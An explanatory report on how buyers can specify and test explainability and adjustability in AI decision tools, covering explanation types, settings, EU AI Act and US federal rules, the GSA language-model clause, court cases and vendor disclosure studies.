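# Explainability and Adjustability as Criteria for Buying AI Decision Tools

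## What it means for a decision tool to be explainable and adjustable

Public bodies and companies buy software that helps their staff decide which container to open, which traveller to question or which patient to see first. This kind of software, called a decision tool, scores, flags, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person or a later process to act on the output. Buyers often ask that such a tool be explainable, meaning that it comes with an account of why it produces the outputs it does, and adjustable, meaning that the buyer or user can change its settings. A setting is anything the buyer or user can change that alters the tool's outputs.

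The vocabulary is not settled. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It acknowledges that people in the field use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently. The European standards body ETSI prefers "explicability", which roughly means showing the steps that led to a result. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) uses "transparency" separately, to mean being open to inspection with nothing hidden. A buyer who uses one of these words in a tender without defining it may get something that matches the term but doesn't meet the buyer's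 needs.

### From input to action

Suppose that a customs service uses a tool to screen 100,000 shipments a month, and that 100 of them hold contraband. The base rate, the share of all cases that are true targets, is 0.1 per cent. For each shipment the tool reads six input fields: the route, the shipper's postcode, the goods description, the declared weight, the declared value and the number of months since the shipper's first shipment. A model that the vendor trained on past inspection results turns these fields into a score from 0 to 100. The score is a position on the vendor's scale, so a score of 81 does not mean an 81 per cent chance of contraband. The software raises an alert for any shipment that scores at or above a threshold, here 70. An officer reads the alert and then opens the container, asks for more papers or releases the goods.

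Real tools are built the same way. US Customs and Border Protection runs the Automated Targeting System, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) calls a "decision support tool". GAO's *Supply Chain Security*, an audit for the US Congress, describes how the agency used it on sea cargo. The system applied a set of weighted rules to give every arriving shipment a risk score, which the agency classed as low, medium or high. Officers generally had to review the data on medium-risk and high-risk shipments. According to the DHS assessment, the rules come from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. A rule might flag a commodity that is rarely imported from a given country.

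The human step is the easiest to overlook. From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, the agency rated less than 1 per cent of arriving maritime shipments as high risk, and officers had to hold those for examination unless evidence justified a waiver. Yet GAO found that the agency had no accurate data on what happened to those shipments. These audits are more than a decade old and the practice may well have changed, but a buyer can plan for the gap they found, because a record of scores alone does not show what people did with the scores.

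### Explanations of the model and of one output

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an explanation "global" if it covers the whole model and "local" if it covers one decision or a small group of them. A global explanation of the customs tool might be that the route affects scores more than any other field. That gives an officer little help with a particular container, because a field that matters on average may have played no part in that container's score.

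An explanation can come from the model itself if the model is interpretable, meaning that a trained person can read and follow its whole calculation. A customs version could be a printed card: three points for a route through a third port, two for a shipper with less than six months of trade, one for an unusually low declared value, and an inspection at five points or more. The full card explains the model, and the points an officer adds up for one shipment explain that output. Access to the formula is not enough to make a model interpretable, however. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible to anyone.

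If the invented tool had no such card and instead combined several hundred decision trees, too many for anyone to follow, it would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Researchers disagree about whether the buyer would have to accept this. Some hold that interpretable models are less accurate, but Phillips and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases they lose no accuracy. A buyer who asks only for "explanations" may therefore receive a post-hoc method when a points card would have been enough.

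A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for a score. For example, if a tool flags a shipment with a score of 81 and the average shipment scores 12, the attribution might divide the 69 points above the average as follows: route 31, shipper postcode 18, months since first shipment 11, declared value 7, declared weight 4, goods description minus 2. One common method, SHAP, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game with the score as the payoff, and compares each input's actual value with a default one. Another, LIME, queries the model on altered copies of the shipment, fits a simple model to the results, and takes the shares from that simple model.

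A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the same shipment, the explanation might be that the score would have been 58, with no alert, if the goods had come by the direct route and every other field had stayed the same. The attribution assigns 31 points to the route, but switching to the direct route lowers the score by only 23. The figures differ because the attribution measures the shipment against average traffic, while the counterfactual compares it with one particular alternative.

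A flagged shipment usually has several counterfactuals. A longer trading history and a different postcode might together have brought the score under 70 as well, and whoever designs the explanation chooses which one the reader sees. Phillips and colleagues point out that counterfactuals need not reveal a system's inner workings, so a vendor can offer them and still protect its intellectual property. In customs, counterfactuals can also help smugglers, because a smuggler who reads that the direct route would have passed knows which route to take.

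Suppose the attribution above is wrong, and the trees relied almost wholly on the postcode. The officer would probably accept it anyway, because she learned in training to look for odd routes and new shippers. The explanation has plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a reader. It lacks faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the decision logic, meaning what makes the tool give one output rather than another. The ISO/IEC draft draws a similar distinction between a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected a decision, and a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what did affect it. Under the draft's definition, an explanation may express either. A vendor could therefore supply only a justification and still call it an explanation, so a buyer has good reason to ask for faithfulness by name.

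The NIST report turns these distinctions into four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand what it supplies.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence.

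A clear but false explanation can satisfy both Explanation and Meaningful, but not Explanation Accuracy, which corresponds to faithfulness. Whether an explanation is accurate does not depend on whether the decision was right. The customs tool could flag a container that does hold contraband but give a false account of why. It could also flag a harmless container and report truthfully that the alert rests on a postcode. That explanation is useful because the officer sees at once that the postcode is mistyped.

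Knowledge Limits covers two situations. The input may lie outside the tool's domain, such as a passenger's suitcase entered into a cargo model, or the tool may have too little confidence in its best answer, as with a route that opened last month. The point at which the tool should decline to answer depends on an internal confidence threshold, so this principle of explainability also involves adjustability. In 2021 the authors knew of only limited work on evaluating this principle, and researchers were still developing measures for Explanation Accuracy. The authors also concluded from the psychological literature that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable, so human practice is not a safe benchmark.

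### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a wider view of what an explanation is. Its guidance for organisations that have to account to individuals for decisions made with AI includes *What goes into an explanation?*, which distinguishes six types of explanation.

| Type | What it covers | A question from the customs example |
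|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to the decision, in non-technical language | Why did the tool flag this shipment? |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review | Who can look at the case again? |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and into training and testing | Which postcode did the tool have for this shipper? |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment | Do honest shippers from some districts face more inspections? |
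| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | What share of the contraband does the tool flag? |
| Impact | Effects on the individual and on society | How long will the goods wait, and at whose cost? |

Each type of explanation can be process-based, showing that the organisation designed and governs the system properly, or outcome-based, explaining a particular result. The ICO treats responsibility as only process-based. A feature attribution supplies part of an outcome-based rationale and very little else, so a tool with an excellent attribution screen can still lack most of the explanations in the table.

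The operator, here the customs officer, has perhaps a minute per alert. She needs a short rationale for that alert, and a warning when the shipment lies outside the tool's limits, so that she can decide how far to rely on the alert. The explanation should help her avoid over-reliance, which means following the tool's output when it is wrong. Her supervisor needs to see patterns across a month of alerts: how many there were, how many of them officers dismissed, and what the inspections found. An explanation of a single score does not help much with that.

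The shipper whose goods are held on the quay wants to contest the decision, correct the data or avoid the same problem next time. The ICO lists contesting a decision and avoiding a repeat of it as purposes of a rationale explanation. The shipper can learn what to dispute from a data explanation, and with whom from a responsibility explanation. Customs may have good reason to withhold part of the rationale from someone who could be a smuggler, but it has much less reason to withhold the name of the office that reviews complaints.

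An auditor who later checks whether the organisation acted properly over time needs more than the fixed explanation on the officer's screen. The auditor needs to run new queries on the tool and read its logs. ETSI requires a log record to identify what triggered an event, and recommends that it include the time, software versions, hardware and data involved. In the customs tool, the trigger includes the threshold in force at that moment.

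The ISO/IEC specification has separate headings for users, developers, providers, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects and authorities, but none for buyers. Yet buyers have to judge the tool before the operator has seen a live alert. A sample explanation in a sales demonstration only shows them what the screen looks like. Buyers need evidence that explanations are faithful across many cases and that the officers can use them.

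### Settings, and who can change them

Changing some settings has much wider effects than changing others. The last column of the table shows one way to divide authority over the customs tool's settings. Another buyer could divide it differently, but every buyer needs some division.

| Setting | What a change does | Who can change it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Moves the score at which alerts begin; every score stays the same | The port supervisor, within limits from headquarters |
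| Weights | Make a field or rule count for more or less, so that scores and their order change | Risk analysts at headquarters, if the vendor gives them access |
| Watchlist or rule list | Adds or removes named shippers or patterns that raise an alert whatever the score | Intelligence staff, as often as daily |
| Instructions to a language model | Alter what the model looks for in text, or how it words its output | The vendor for the base text, a customs administrator for additions |
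| Retraining | Fits the model to new data and can change every score | The vendor, with the buyer's data and written consent |

The instructions matter only if the tool contains a language model, for instance to read the goods description or to draft a note to the officer. They are plain text, so they are easy to change without programming skill, but also without anyone noticing that the tool now behaves differently. Other methods fall between rewriting instructions and full retraining, such as fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) list these in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* as existing ways to correct a deployed model, but judge that much work remains, especially for systems with many interacting parts.

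An officer who releases a flagged shipment overrides one output but doesn't adjust the tool, which will still flag an identical shipment tomorrow. Buyers who ask for "human control" may want staff to be able to override individual outputs, change the tool's settings, or both. Overrides and settings changes require different permissions and different records.

Changing a setting can also make an explanation out of date. If the supervisor lowers the threshold from 70 to 55, the flagged shipment keeps its score of 81 and its attribution stays correct. But the counterfactual becomes false, because the direct route would have scored 58, which now raises an alert. Retraining can invalidate both the attribution and the counterfactual. Either change can also make the evidence on which the buyer chose the tool out of date. A lower threshold can raise both the detection rate (the share of true targets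 that the tool flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags), so figures measured at 70 do not describe the tool's performance at 55.

### The stages of a purchase

The standard for public procurement of AI from the engineering association IEEE (2025) covers, in order, defining the problem, preparing a solicitation, evaluating vendors and their solutions, negotiating the contract, and monitoring. Five stages are enough for checking explainability and adjustability: specification, bids, acceptance test, contract and use.

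At the specification stage, the customs service has no tool to examine, so it can only examine its own wording. It can write down who needs which explanation, which settings it wants and who will control each one. It can also ask how each requirement would be verified. Shen and colleagues, who studied a Canadian government directive and World Economic Forum guidelines on buying AI, argue that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection. "The tool shall be explainable" is one such requirement. "An officer shall see, for each alert, the three fields that most raised the score" is better, though the service would still need to test whether the fields shown are the ones that most raised the score.

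Bids consist mainly of documents, from which the buyer can learn whether the model is interpretable, which post-hoc method the vendor uses, which settings exist and who controls them. ETSI requires documentation that a layperson can follow, covering the system's purpose, the source and role of its data and the party liable for each element. It also requires designers to publish the accuracy they expect, and recommends measuring it by recall (also called the detection rate) and precision (the share of alerts that are correct). At this stage the buyer can check that the documents exist and agree with one another, but can't check until the next stage whether the tool behaves as they describe.

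An acceptance test is one the tool must pass, on the buyer's terms, before the buyer accepts and pays for it. It gives the buyer a first chance to check whether explanations are faithful, for example by changing the fields an explanation names and seeing how the score responds. The buyer can also check whether officers understand the explanations, and can change each setting and measure the effect. If a bidder will lend a working copy, the buyer can run the test before signing the contract. Otherwise, the contract has to make acceptance and payment depend on passing the test.

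The contract determines whether the buyer has the right to change a setting without the vendor's permission, gets notice before the vendor retrains or updates the model, has access to logs, and gets a new test after a major change. Buyers only need to read the draft to check for these terms, which no test of the tool can show.

The customs service can check some things only once the tool is in use, as new routes open, shippers change their habits, and the supervisor moves the threshold when the inspection bay is full. It can then compare alerts with inspection results, see whether the tool abstains on unfamiliar shipments, and check that the log shows who changed which setting and when. These checks all require records of what officers did with each alert, which the service has to ask for when it writes the specification.

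## What laws, contract rules and courts require

The law already requires some of what a buyer might write into a specification. Several rules require vendors to document their tools and make human oversight possible, and others require buyers to understand and check the tools they use. These rules vary widely in scope. Most of the duties to explain also don't specify whether the explanation must be faithful to the decision logic, which is the point that matters most to a buyer.

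### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In a purchase these are normally the vendor and the buyer. The Act's duties on explanation and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including remote biometric identification, assessing the risk a traveller poses at the border, several kinds of police work, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The others are AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which in the 2024 text include medical devices. Military, defence and national security uses are exempt.

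The customs tool that scores shipments may well fall outside both groups. The border entries in Annex III concern people, not cargo, and under recital 59, tools for the administrative proceedings of customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. A tool that scored passengers instead of shipments would probably be high-risk. A weapons scanner at a stadium entrance is harder to classify, because Annex III has no specific entry for weapons detection. Article 6(3) also lets a provider treat a listed system that does not profile people as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A buyer therefore needs the vendor's classification in writing before relying on any of the articles below.

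Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These instructions must give the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances that create risks, and how to collect and read the logs. The wording on explanation is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A vendor whose tool has no explanation screen could argue that this item does not apply, but it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

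Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people who supervise it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that rule for police, migration and border work. Article 14 provides for overriding and stopping the system, but it does not entitle the deployer to move a threshold or change a weight.

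Article 26 requires a buyer, as deployer, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Errors may come to light in litigation two years later, so a buyer may want to keep logs for longer than six months where data protection law allows it.

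Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. Exceptions in other EU or national law can also limit it, which matters for police and border tools.

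Article 86 requires the buyer to answer, but the vendor has much of the information needed for an answer. An account of the system's "role" could also give little detail. A hospital might truthfully tell a patient that a triage score placed her in the second group and that a nurse then confirmed the placement, without explaining why she received that score.

### When a buyer takes on the provider's duties

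Adjustability has a legal cost under the Act. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider if it does one of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the resulting duties differently;
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

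The buyer must then carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and maintain the technical documentation and a quality management system. The original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

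Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, if the vendor of a tool that scores travellers assessed it for thresholds between 60 and 80, a supervisor who lowers the threshold from 70 to 65 is making a planned change. Lowering it to 40 is a change that nobody assessed, and whether it is substantial depends on how it affects accuracy and the other requirements. The same question is more pressing when the tool is retrained on the buyer's own data. The customs service could also make a substantial modification without changing the software, by using its cargo tool to decide which travellers to question.

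A buyer who wants to adjust a tool's settings should ask the vendor to include the intended range of each setting in the conformity assessment. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions to describe any changes the provider determined in advance, so the buyer can check them to see whether the vendor has done this.

### When the EU duties start

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates apply to Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26.

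It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that structure it was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, was postponed. On one reading, the right covers no systems until December 2027. On another, the list in Annex III is enough to identify the systems, and people can already request explanations. Buyers should check the dates in the amended Article 113, and the cautious course is to be ready to answer such requests now.

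Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties took effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public buyer who signs in 2026 could therefore use a tool for several years before Article 13 obliges the vendor to document it, so the contract has to require that documentation in the meantime.

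### US federal memoranda

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda that bind federal agencies and apply to vendors only through contracts.

M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Medical, law enforcement and border uses can qualify, but the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the tool, train its operators, ensure human oversight and accountability, offer affected people a human review or appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply,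 and an agency must stop using a tool that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The minimum practices do not include explaining each output.

Under the memorandum, an agency must also test a tool when the vendor withholds the source code, model or data. It can, for instance, send the tool queries and observe the outputs, or have the vendor run the tool on the agency's evaluation data. The agency can use the same queries to check faithfulness.

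M-25-22 covers acquisition and applies to solicitations from about October 2025 onwards. It directs agencies to write contract terms on data rights, testing and monitoring during the contract, and switching suppliers. It also directs agencies to make sure vendors of high-impact AI help them meet M-25-21. It does not define a test for explanations, so what an agency can enforce depends on the clause its contracting officer puts in the contract.

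### The GSA clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing programs for the rest of the government, has written such a clause, numbered 552.239-7001. It went through three versions in 2026, which narrowed the duty to show intermediate steps.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and required a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that used reasoning, retrieval or agentic processes (in which the software takes a series of actions towards a goal) had to summarise the steps from input to output. The summary had to include decision points, the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another, and links to and excerpts from every source. On request, contractors also had to provide existing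 commercial documentation on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters".

Industry objected to the breadth of the March draft. The June version, which GSA opened for comment until 3 August, applied only to large language models (LLMs) that process government data. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, a protection that the March draft lacked.

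GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. Its new oversight sentence, quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, requires the LLM to provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability for the contracted use. A system that uses reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps must make available a summary of its recorded steps. The government must be able to get this summary through the user interface, where there is one, through a documented programming interface, and in an audit trail. According to MeriTalk, the clause specifies that the summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

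The difference from March is considerable. Suppose a language model reads the goods description on a shipment, looks up two tariff entries and drafts a note recommending inspection. A summary of recorded steps would list the lookup, the entries it returned and the note, but it would not establish that the entries influenced the recommendation. GSA seems to have been careful to require only what a vendor can deliver. An agency that presents the summary to an officer as "why the system flagged this" would be overstating what the clause requires the summary to show.

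The final clause also covers fewer products. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only if the LLM function is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and if government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. The clause does not apply if the LLM is incidental to the product or serves only the contractor's back office. It also does not cover a conventional scoring model like the customs tool, even if the model's errors could do serious harm.

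The March text included logs in the "data outputs" that the government would own, but Mondaq reports that the final text excludes logs and metadata. The audit trail must be accessible, but a buyer who wants to keep it after the contract ends should say so in the order. The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial terms, so a licence that forbids customers to test the product cannot take away the testing rights in the clause.

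Those rights are broad. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the provision that lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend use at any time. An agency could make the accuracy of the step summaries one of those factors. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to another listed factor, "unsolicited ideological content", because people could interpret it very differently. An undefined test for "good explanations" would be open to the same objection.

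The clause also requires the contractor to report changes. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the LLM. If the model's developer withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice. FedScoop reports that the contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially worsens bias, safeguards or performance. The March draft had also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep the old version available for 30 days alongside a major new one, which would have given agencies time to repeat an acceptance test. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires contractors to make best efforts to provide access to the successor when a third-party developer withdraws a model.

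For now the clause is a "class deviation", a change GSA has made to its own purchasing rules ahead of formal rulemaking. According to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the new language in such deviations applies to solicitations from the effective date, contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and it lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation. GSA posts the official text on Acquisition.gov and does not plan to publish line-by-line comparisons. Anyone who drafts an order should work from that text, since MeriTalk and the law firms partly paraphrase it.

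### Three court cases

Courts have addressed the subject in cases involving people who could not find out why a tool had treated them as it did or whether it worked properly.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given it. When she tried to enforce that finding, the dispute went to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

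The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, showing to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much she could see. National law could not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

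A vendor's refusal to disclose the logic does not end the buyer's duty to answer such a request, so the buyer needs a contract that gives it the actual logic, or at least obliges the vendor to give it to the authority. The right belongs to individuals, not companies, and covers only solely automated decisions. The Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is itself such a decision when the recipient draws strongly on it, so a tool that only produces a score can still qualify. Police tools mostly come under a separate directive, whose right of access has no equivalent clause about logic.

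The second case concerned bias. South Wales Police used live facial recognition software from NEC to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use at two events in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled for him in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, on three grounds. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Its data protection assessment was deficient. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

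The equality point is the one that concerns purchasing. The force had never checked, directly or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. NEC would not release the details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that the force could not delegate its equality duty. The force had figures on the people the software had matched, but it deleted everyone else's data almost at once. It therefore did not know the make-up of the whole crowd, and nobody could compare false alarm rates between groups. An officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not accept this as a defence.

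The force lost because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the Court did not find that it was. A British public body therefore takes on the same legal risk when it buys a tool it cannot check. A good explanation of each match would not have helped the force, because bias shows up in error rates across groups of people.

The third case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District*, dates from 2017. The district rated its teachers with EVAAS, SAS Institute software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers argued that this violated due process under the US Constitution because they could not check scores that might lead to their dismissal.

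A federal district court refused to dismiss that claim before trial, although it rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The judge noted that errors could come from data entry or from the code, and that the teachers had no way to detect them. The district conceded that recalculating one teacher's score could change every other teacher's score, so it did not promptly fix mistakes it knew about. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling is therefore not a final judgment, and it does not bind other courts. Public buyers in the United States can still take it as a clear warning, especially about tools in which a single correction affects everybody's results.

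### Does any rule require a faithful explanation?

| Rule | What it requires | Must an explanation match the decision logic? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output | The instructions must be correct; no separate test for explanations of single outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | It must be "clear and meaningful"; accuracy is not mentioned |
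| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | An explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" | In substance yes, but with no method of measuring it |
| OMB M-25-21 | Testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeal | No duty to explain single outputs |
| GSA clause | A summary of recorded steps | No; internal reasoning is expressly outside the duty |
| *Bridges* | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Not at issue |
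| *Houston* | A fair chance to check the score | The claim was about verifying the score, not explaining it |

*Dun & Bradstreet* comes closest, because it requires a company to explain the procedure "actually applied". A plausible account of some other procedure would fail. But the Court did not say how to establish that an explanation is accurate, and it set no test or error rate for explanations. A customer can't test an explanation herself, because she sees only one output and has no access to the model. An authority or a court could, if it had the expertise and the vendor's cooperation.

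Articles 14 and 86 can reasonably be read as implicitly requiring faithfulness too, since a false explanation is hardly "meaningful" and a supervisor can't "correctly interpret" an output from a misleading account. A court may adopt this reading, but none has confirmed it, so a buyer can't rely on it to reject a delivery. The same vendor could point to an attribution screen, a set of instructions and a training course, and claim with some justification that it had complied with the text.

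The Wales and Houston cases suggest that testing a tool's results can also protect people. In both, the problem was that nobody outside the vendor had checked those results. A buyer can often test results even when it is hard to test whether the tool's explanations are faithful, and the results give more direct evidence of harm to groups of people. Neither check replaces the other, because a tool with equal error rates across groups can still give a traveller a false reason for an alert.

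### The vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors have good reason to keep some things confidential. A competitor who obtained a model's weights could copy the product without paying to develop it. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) extends this argument to the logs of language models. A contractor's carefully written instructions and the government's files enter the model's context window, its temporary working memory, together. The system then logs its intermediate steps, and according to the article, these logs capture the contractor's proprietary logic. A government that can read the logs can therefore learn the trade secret even if it never requests it.

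A second argument comes from BSA, a trade association of software companies. It commented on GSA's proposal that companies that build products on top of LLMs cannot comply with most of the requirements, because the original developers of those models control the measures involved. A small vendor of customs software may well have no more insight into the model inside its product than the customs service has.

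Vendors' objections are partly right. Buyers can do without much of what vendors most want to protect, because they can learn a lot by changing inputs and observing outputs, as M-25-21 already provides. When buyers need more, vendors can disclose it confidentially. GSA's March draft asked for documentation under confidentiality protections, and under *Dun & Bradstreet*, disputed secrets go to an authority or a court. If a vendor is unable to answer a buyer's questions, that is a sound reason not to ask it to promise answers, but it doesn't reduce the buyer's risk. If nobody in the supply chain can answer them, that is relevant to the purchase.

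The judge in Houston said that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The public body then loses the use of what it paid for. In *Bridges*, too, the police force bore the consequences of NEC's silence. Public buyers therefore have a strong reason to agree on access before they sign, while they can still choose another vendor.

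Other lawyers' reports also cast doubt on the claim about logs. PubK, a US publisher on government contracting, cites studies in which language models' "reasoning" traces do not necessarily relate to the final output. It concludes that the traces are probably insufficient to replace an agency's own documented judgment when it chooses a contractor. Logs can still reveal a contractor's instructions and the order of its workflow, so part of the secrecy concern remains. But if a trace does not reliably show how the model reached its answer, disclosing it is less risky for vendors than IPWatchdog suggests, and it is less useful to buyers as an explanation.

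## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Until a buyer can test a tool, most of what it knows about the tool comes from the vendor, which may answer questions fully, answer vaguely or refuse. In the closest look at such answers so far, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 forms that vendors had filled in for local governments in the United States. Most of the forms described what the tool was for but gave little usable information about how the vendor had trained or tested it.

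The problem predates the current wave of AI products. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018) analysed open-records requests to 42 US agencies about the algorithms they used. According to Kuehnert and colleagues' summary, the agencies consistently lacked access to basic information, such as the training data or the inputs the software used to reach its decisions. Citizens' right to see public records was therefore of little use, because the agencies didn't have this information to release.

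### What happens when cities ask

Since then some agencies have started to ask. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. The employees described some cooperative vendors, including a drone company that was open about its system's limitations, which let the city keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. They had many more stories of vendors who refused to share information. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they declined to answer AI questions in a tender. They withheld training data and model weights, and some would not give accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. South Wales Police lost in court partly because it had never checked whether its software's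 accuracy differed between such groups.

Some risks never came up because buyers didn't ask about them. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information. Other cities asked questions but couldn't interpret the answers. A privacy manager whom the researchers call Jennifer said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but could not tell whether the figures they received were good. Vendors also measured performance on their own private datasets, so officials had trouble comparing figures across vendors.

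Whether a vendor lost the sale by refusing to answer depended on who in the city could stop the purchase. One city's policy required an AI review before any purchase and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer, the director responsible rejected the product. Reviewers elsewhere could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

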